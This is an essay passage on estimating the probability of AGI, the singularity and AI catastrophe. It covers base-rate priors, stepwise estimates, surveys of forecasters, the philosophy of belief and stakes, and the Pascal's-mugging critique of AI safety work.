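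Treating each calendar year as one trial is also odd, since a year of AI research now involves far more people and computers than one in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research labour, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so more trials would fall before 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent using labour, and to 15 per cent using computing power. His published figures average over these versions and give some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

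| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate for 2100 is well below the two-thirds probability that Karnofsky gave transformative AI by that date, but only three bits of evidence would raise it to two-thirds.

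MacAskill's objection to Ord's starting date applies here too. People were trying to save themselves work long before 1956, and if you count failures from 5000 BC, the chance of success by 2036 falls to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson replies that people made much less technological progress in a year during the Bronze Age than they do now. If you weight each year by its progress, the estimate is about 3 per cent, close to the original 4.

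A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, made the more basic objection that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson agrees that research is not a series of lottery draws, and treats the formula as a way to spread credence over the total time AGI might take. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simple model to within a factor of two, because the number of remaining steps was unknown.

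The model's result is a prior because it leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. Some people regard that evidence as the most important there is, and Davidson lists its omission among the model's weaknesses.

### Steady growth and the longer record

Past economic growth provides a different base rate for whether AI will transform the economy. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without permanently raising the rate, so perhaps AI won't raise it either.

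The usual reply is to look further back. For most of the time since farming began, the world economy took centuries to double. At 3 per cent a year, it doubles in about 23 years. Someone in 1700 who projected the growth of earlier centuries forward would have failed to predict the industrial revolution. A common explanation for the long acceleration is that more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed still more people. That loop weakened when families grew richer and began to have fewer children. Machines that can do research might restart it, because an economy could use its output to build more of them.

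World output has not grown by 15 per cent in any of the past 200 years. If we count those years as 200 failures and use a starting chance of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives a 1/500 chance of such growth next year and about an 8 per cent chance that it happens at least once by 2070. This calculation is crude, but it shows that two centuries without explosive growth don't justify near-certainty that there will be none in the next half-century.

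The longer record can mislead too. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

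### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the singularity deserves a low credence because of the growth it requires. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that self-improving machines will keep getting more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. In one model that Bostrom uses, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

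Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible, or having a low prior. He considers the singularity implausible because growth processes so often slow down. He puts no number on the prior, and the number of lives at stake plays no part in it.

He gives several reasons to expect that here, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In chip research, productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by using far more money and labour.

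The chip figures weaken the case for accelerating progress less than they seem to. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period, so the research effort needed to maintain the pace rose by only about 14 per cent with each doubling. If machines did the research, and each doubling in capacity let them do over 14 per cent more of it, progress would speed up even though the problems were getting harder.

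That calculation assumes that progress needs only research, but Thorstad points out that other steps can be bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better computers require mines, factories and power stations, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. There are also physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes days, but they are less persuasive against a slower one, because a tenfold increase in the pace of research would still fit a century of progress into a decade.

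Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

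Whether growth looks steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. In the standard chess rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description to use. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says they have not offered a plausible one.

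His argument works best against the fastest versions of the singularity. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows decades for each of his steps, so that pace might be fast enough for him.

It is also unclear how low a prior Thorstad's examples could support. If a hundred growth processes had all levelled off too early, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 1 in 100 chance of not doing so. Like the record of failed prophecies, this is a reason for scepticism, but seven bits of evidence could overcome it.

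### Ten steps to less than 1 per cent

You can also get a low probability by listing everything that has to happen before transformative AI arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 per cent. Neither author was hostile to AI. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

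The definition of transformative AI here is demanding. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, and it must already be in use on a large scale. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
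| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure is for cost. They estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. AI might need far less computing power than a brain, but they thought this was unlikely to make up the remaining difference.

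A common objection to estimates like this is that the steps are not independent. Suppose there are ten steps, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of success if progress is fast and a 30 per cent chance if it is slow, which averages to 60 per cent. Multiplying ten of those averages together gives 0.6 per cent, but the true chance that all ten steps succeed is about 17 per cent, almost all of it from the case where progress is fast. It is a mistake to use 60 per cent for every step, because once the first step has succeeded, progress is probably fast. The second step then has a 75 per cent chance, and if it succeeds too, the third has an 84 per cent chance.

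Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and say they avoided this problem by asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. In a world on the way to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than they do today. They also think war and regulation become more likely in that world, which lowers their overall estimate.

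Some of their figures still look low for conditional ones. They estimate the chance of success on robots after assuming machines that learn faster than people and work for less than $25 an hour, and such machines could work on robotics. But raising the figure for robots to 85 per cent, for chips and power to 70, and for fast learning to 60 only brings the total to about 1.3 per cent. The objection therefore doesn't refute their estimate unless success on one step raises the probability of the others much more than they assumed. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the cost of computing and how demanding the definition of transformative AI should be. A world in which AI does nearly all office work but robots are scarce would fail their test, though many people would still call it transformed.

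Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that transformative AGI by 2043 has a probability of 0.4 per cent, it would take only eight bits of evidence to raise that to even odds. They also expected much higher probabilities for later dates.

### How far apart the forecasters are

People can reach such different answers without mentioning the stakes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tried to find out why by having people who disagreed work together. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had recommended. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median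 concerned participant 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. This is narrower than asking whether a singularity will happen, since a singularity might go well.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that the discussion was not the reason they had changed their forecasts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views.

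The two groups' probabilities were still much closer to each other than either was to the one implied by the argument from stakes. At the end, their medians were about eight bits apart. One sceptic gave a probability of one in a billion, and raising that to even odds would take 30 bits of evidence. Reaching even odds from the full leverage penalty on people who decide the fate of 10^80 life-centuries would take 226 bits.

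The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that very capable AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and the median in the concerned group was 88 per cent. So the sceptics' low probability of catastrophe did not come from a low prior on powerful AI.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year by 2070 was 43 per cent, and the sceptics' was 2 per cent. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks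 that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and long delays before businesses adopted new technology. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups also started from different assumptions about the world, in effect choosing different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out. Unlike the concerned group, the sceptics gave little weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views.

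The study didn't measure how much of the gap these assumptions explain, but it does show that short-term forecasts explain little of it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that answering one of the best questions they found, whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities such as self-replication by 2030, would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation either, because the participants summarised each other's arguments well. The most likely remaining causes are different priors, different standards of evidence and social influences. For many participants, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

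None of this requires treating a terrible outcome as a reason to lower its probability. One sceptic described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

### Forecasts and results in 2026

Those forecasts date from 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports newer ones from the institute's panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Moving from Davidson's central estimate of 20 per cent by 2100 to the median expert's 80 per cent takes four bits of evidence.

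In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is some reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, although a system can do well on a benchmark and still be of limited use in a job.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect it sooner. In July 2026, they forecast the "first general AI system" for October 2032. Such a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. They forecast "weakly general AI", a less demanding target, for August 2028. Metaculus users choose to take part, so they may be more enthusiastic about AI than other forecasters.

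Some newer evidence also bears on Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

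This is much faster than the linear gains Thorstad described, but it doesn't refute him. Three years is a short time, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Companies also greatly increased their spending on computing over the same period, so the trend doesn't show that AI was improving itself.

Evidence about self-improvement is harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both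 results.

Davidson's formula can't directly account for new AI results. In its simplest version, it counts only the years without AGI, so the probability of AGI in the next year fell from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 369 at the end of 2025, regardless of what AI systems became able to do in between. Forecasters have to include those results afterwards, by updating the prior with a likelihood ratio.

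Suppose results like these are 20 times as likely if AGI arrives on the forecaster's schedule as if it doesn't. The figure is only an example, and people will disagree about it. The table applies this ratio to several of the priors above and to the prior of someone who gives the singularity a probability of 10^-68 because of the stakes.

| Starting point | Before | After evidence of 20 to 1 | Bits needed for even odds |
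|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central estimate for 2036 | 8% | 63% | 3.5 |
| Davidson's low estimate for 2036 | 1% | 17% | 6.6 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders for 2043 | 0.4% | 7% | 8 |
| A prior set by the stakes | 10^-68 | 2 × 10^-67 | 226 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already accounted for what AI could do in 2023, so for them only later results count as new evidence. The first three forecasters would still disagree afterwards, but each would have changed their estimate meaningfully, and a few more results of the same strength would bring them close together. The forecaster in the last row would have hardly changed theirs.

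That person would also change their probability in response to irrelevant discoveries. Suppose a physicist showed that civilisations could support 10^30 times as many digital minds by waiting for the universe to cool. A prior that shrinks in proportion to the stakes would fall by the same factor, even though the discovery has no bearing on whether machines can design better machines. Offsetting that fall would take about 100 bits of evidence about AI. Davidson's estimate would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the stakes.

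## Credence, outright belief and action when the stakes are extreme

A forecaster might give AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. She would probably say she doesn't believe it will arrive by then, but she may still think her government should prepare for it. When somebody says they "don't believe in the singularity", it is often unclear whether they mean that they don't expect it to happen or that there is no need to prepare for it.

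*The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson 2020) describes outright belief as having only three options: you can believe a claim, disbelieve it or withhold belief. Credence comes in degrees. The simplest link between them is a threshold, as in the "Lockean thesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes as the view that you should believe a claim if and only if your credence in it is above some fixed level.

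A fixed level causes problems, as the lottery paradox shows. If the level is 90 per cent and a fair lottery has 100 tickets, you should believe that each ticket will lose, although you know that one will win. Forecasts of the singularity can raise the same problem. Suppose you give it an even chance of happening in the next 100 years and think each decade equally likely. Each decade then has a 5 per cent chance, so you should believe, for each decade, that the singularity won't happen in it, even though you don't believe that the whole century will pass without one.

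*Belief* (MacFarlane 2023) attributes to "radical Bayesians" the view that outright belief is good for nothing once we have credences. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) argues that we need it because nobody can weigh every possibility before acting. Someone choosing a train, for example, ignores the chance that the scanner will reject their ticket. We treat many uncertain claims as true to keep our reasoning manageable, and stop doing so when a mistake would be too serious.

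### When the stakes raise the threshold

Suppose you are at a station in Boston and a man tells you that the next train stops at Foxboro. If you hardly care whether it does, you can reasonably believe him, but if your career depends on reaching Foxboro soon, his word no longer seems enough. "Pragmatic encroachment" is the view that practical facts like these can affect what you know or are justified in believing. In its most common form, you need more evidence when the stakes are higher. The example is adapted from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who argued in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology* (2007) that knowledge is not purely epistemic. Jason Stanley used similar pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

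On one view, believing a claim means having enough credence in it that it is rational to act as if it were true. Suppose a precaution means giving up 1 unit of value but would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if a singularity came. Skipping it makes sense only if your credence in a singularity is below 1 in 1,000. So it is rational to act as if there will be no singularity only if you are more than 99.9 per cent sure that there won't be one.

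The next table compares that threshold with a lower one of 95 per cent. For simplicity, it uses the same threshold for belief and disbelief, although wrongly believing and wrongly disbelieving may not be equally harmful.

| Credence in a singularity | Threshold of 95% | Threshold of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Believes it won't happen | Believes it won't happen |
| 2% | Believes it won't happen | Withholds belief |
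| 50% | Withholds belief | Withholds belief |
| 98% | Believes it will happen | Withholds belief |

The person in the last row might be deciding whether to spend her retirement savings because she expects a singularity to make them useless. If she is wrong, she will be poor in old age, so she may be right to withhold belief. This is the best case for letting the stakes count against the singularity, but her credence is still 98 per cent. The stakes also count against the confident sceptic in the second row, who can no longer believe outright that there won't be a singularity.

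Astronomical stakes make disbelief in a singularity much harder to justify. Suppose a precaution would sacrifice one life but save 10^35 lives if there is a singularity. By expected value, you can then rely on there being no singularity only if your credence in one is below 10^-35. Under the argument from stakes, your credence would be about that low before you had looked at any evidence. On the encroachment view, stakes that large are a reason to demand more evidence before you become so confident.

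This depends on having a precaution to take. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019), Fantl and McGrath claim only that a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge in some pairs of cases, and they deny that higher stakes always make it harder to know something. If nothing you could do would affect a singularity or how you fared in one, the size of the stakes would give you no reason to raise the threshold.

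### Objections to encroachment

The obvious reply is that stakes affect only what you should do. In an example from Ross and Schroeder, a friend tells Sarah that a sandwich is almond butter. She can offer it to a guest with no allergies, but if her guest is a nephew who could die from eating peanut butter, she should give him a tuna sandwich instead. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), critics say of a similar case that the evidence is the same and only the right action has changed. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, considers a related reply, that high stakes can stop you from using something you know as a reason to act, without stopping you from knowing it.

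Encroachment also seems to make knowledge too easy to gain and lose. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne imagine a passenger who is unsure where a train goes and learns that an attendant charges $500 to answer questions. Asking is now so expensive that it makes sense just to board. On some versions of the view, the passenger comes to know where the train goes as a result. By the same logic, a sceptic could come to know that no singularity is coming because precautions had become too expensive.

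Fantl and McGrath think their own version avoids this result, because a high fee doesn't give the passenger enough warrant to use the claim as a reason. But they reluctantly accept that you might lose knowledge when you learn that an important interview depends on the train, and regain it when the interview is cancelled. They find this counterintuitive, but the alternative they see is to say that knowledge requires certainty.

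Which practical considerations should count is also hard to say. Encroachers usually want to include the risk of missing an interview but exclude bribes, threats and the prospect of heaven or hell. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip 2025) argues that none of the most promising principles successfully separates the two groups. If threats count, Pascal's mugger could change what you are justified in believing by naming a larger number.

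Their alternative is that evidence often permits more than one attitude. They imagine two Manchester City fans whose model gives the team a 90 per cent chance of beating the bottom-ranked club. One fan believes the team will win and the other suspends judgment, and neither has made a mistake. When both attitudes are permissible, practical considerations can decide between them. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that there will be no singularity in the next 20 years might therefore be permitted to believe there won't be one, but have good practical reasons to keep the question open.

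Ross and Schroeder accept that stakes can affect knowledge, but they deny that belief is just high credence. If a singularity happened, a forecaster who had given it a 2 per cent chance could say that she had never ruled it out, whereas someone who had believed outright that it wouldn't happen would have been wrong.

These disagreements matter less for the singularity than the view, shared by most of the philosophers involved, that credence should follow the evidence. Ross and Schroeder cite Stanley as a dissenter.

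### What you expect to think later

The rule that undermined Szabo's point about fragile estimates can also be used to check a credence without settling what belief is. If you expect to respond rationally to new evidence, your credence today must equal the average of the credences you might have later.

Suppose your credence in a claim is 1 per cent today, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 50 per cent. Your credence can't be below zero in the other cases, so your average future credence is at least q × 50 per cent. That average has to equal today's 1 per cent, so q can't be more than 2 per cent. More generally, the chance that your credence will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. This holds even if the peak is brief, because you can take the average at the first moment your credence gets that high.

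In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applies this rule to existential catastrophe from AI. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a new model came out, even if they could have predicted that models would improve, and he had made the same mistake himself.

You can follow the rule and still predict which way your credence will move. If you are 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election, you should be 99 per cent sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise your credence to 100 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely rise, because the fall would be much larger.

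Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Your credence in catastrophe today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is still an abstraction, so you may underestimate how worried you will be. If you guess 20 per cent instead of 50, your credence today comes out at 18 per cent. Somebody could take advantage of this. You would agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, you will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because you expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you. When the time comes, you will value it at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

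In a 2021 report, he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the probability of the advanced systems that might cause one at 65 per cent. Together these figures imply a chance of survival of about 92 per cent if such systems were built. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than those odds warranted when actually facing machines that could outdo humans at science and strategy. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though by his own earlier figures an increase that large should have had less than an even chance of happening.

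The rule is much stricter for people with very low credences. Carlsmith uses the example of Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, though Thorstad later called it too generous and doubted that such estimates make good methodological sense. Anyone with that credence must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their credence will ever reach 1 per cent. Suppose they expect GPT-6 to be impressive, it is about as impressive as they expected, and their credence then rises to 1 per cent. Either their old estimate was too low or they are overreacting now.

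The same limits apply to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99 per cent must think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that they will ever drop to 99 per cent or below. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone who was worried about AI say, in effect, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. But if a result would have made that person more worried, not finding it should reassure them at least a little.

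Some people with a low credence should still expect to become more worried for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, you have a 10 per cent chance of dying, so your credence in dying is 8 per cent now. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your credence will then rise to 10 per cent, although you will probably survive. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe could be in the same position. But the missing sign justifies only a rise from 8 to 10 per cent, and a jump to 50 would need further evidence.

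Carlsmith warns against applying the rule too rigidly. If you have a phobia of flying, you can predict that you will be more afraid on the plane, but that is no reason to think now that the plane is more likely to crash. People also give probabilities they don't really mean. Asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato, you might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40, and it would be silly to conclude that you had received ten billion to one evidence in between. If your old credence was wrong, he thinks you should say "oops" and change it, even if the change makes your earlier self look irrational.

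If you give the singularity a credence of one in 10^68 because of the stakes, the chance that you will ever think it as likely as not should be at most 2 in 10^68. That is roughly the chance of winning eight lotteries in a row at 300 million to one each. Anyone who thinks it even slightly possible that good evidence will one day persuade them already has a far higher credence. If they stand by the lower number, they may be using it to mean "obviously not", as the person in the potato example does.

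### When acting on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

People often call work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging because each person has such a small chance of making the difference. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses the probability that the whole effort will succeed with the share that each extra unit of work contributes. Many people and dollars contribute to any large project that either succeeds or fails, so each adds only a tiny share of the chance of success. He would call the work a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

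Suppose 10,000 researchers could together reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. On average, each would reduce it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, each would save an expected 8,000 lives, not counting future people. An extra researcher who contributed only a tenth of the average would still save an expected 800.

Voting has the same structure, since the voters together certainly decide an election but a single vote hardly ever does. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, points out that people don't reject voting or campaigning for that reason. His *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015) compares working on AI safety with being one more researcher looking for a malaria cure or one more worker helping to contain Ebola. He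 says that most people who work on AI risk think their chance of affecting the outcome is low but real.

Yudkowsky has put a number on his refusal to argue from tiny probabilities. He said he would disown any case for his own institute that gave it no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, because he doesn't take up long-term projects at odds like that (although he sometimes avoids dangers that small). He was responding to a complaint about a talk on AI risk. The talk multiplied four probabilities:

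- 80 per cent that people eventually build AI
- 80 per cent that AI without safeguards would kill us
- 40 per cent that we manage to build safeguards
- 30 per cent that current work is the reason we manage it

The product is a little under 8 per cent. Yudkowsky doubted some of these figures, but he thought a probability of about that size was a normal reason to act, much like the odds that lead people to start internet companies.

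A critic asked what donor could be confident enough to use the last figure. It would have to mean a 30 per cent chance that humanity survives with the donor's chosen organisation and dies without it. This is a good objection. If we replace 30 per cent with 0.3 per cent, the product falls to about 1 in 1,300, and with 0.1 per cent to about 1 in 3,900, which is below Yudkowsky's limit.

Other critics accept the distinction between the whole effort and each person's share, but think the share is what matters to someone choosing a career. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one of them asked how large your own effect on the probability must be before you devote your working life to AI, rather than taking easy precautions comparable to wearing a seatbelt. Voting takes only about an hour, so it is a poor guide to how to spend a 40-year career.

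What a researcher gives up matters, but it doesn't show that one chance in a million is too small to act on. If all 10,000 researchers in the earlier example ignored their own share because it was so small, the chance of survival would be one percentage point lower. A person can still decide that another career would do more good, or that they don't want to make the sacrifice.

*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a blog post, suggests that people use the label "Pascal's wager" mainly when a conclusion would require them to change their lives. It says that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging should seriously reconsider. That limit makes sense for the risk as a whole, but one person's chance of changing the outcome will often be well below it. Most voters in a national election, for example, have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding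 the result.

A small chance of doing good may also come with a small chance of doing harm. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, raises an objection to AI safety that resembles the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager. He considers the case for doom speculative and thinks it just as plausible that AI would bring about a utopia that we should hurry to reach. Another participant in the forum discussion says that people who work on AI safety mostly agree that some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, but disagree about which ones.

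This reduces the expected benefit, but finite gains and losses rarely cancel exactly. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by one in five million on average. In the earlier example, that would be 1,600 lives instead of 8,000. Someone who can't say whether their work is more likely to help or to harm can't calculate this average, which is a better reason to hesitate than the small size of their share.

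The charge of Pascal's mugging does fit one common argument. A commenter replied to Wiblin that most of the arguments they heard for work on existential risk resembled Bostrom's, which holds that even a minute reduction in the risk has enormous expected value because the future could be so large. Someone who gives their own work one chance in 10^20 of mattering, and relies on 10^58 future lives to justify it, needs an answer to the mugger. One way to decline the mugger's offer is to ignore tiny probabilities or put a limit on value.

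Declining for those reasons doesn't require a low credence in the singularity. As one critic on the forum said, the decision to donate should depend on the probability that you will improve the outcome, rather than the probability of doom.
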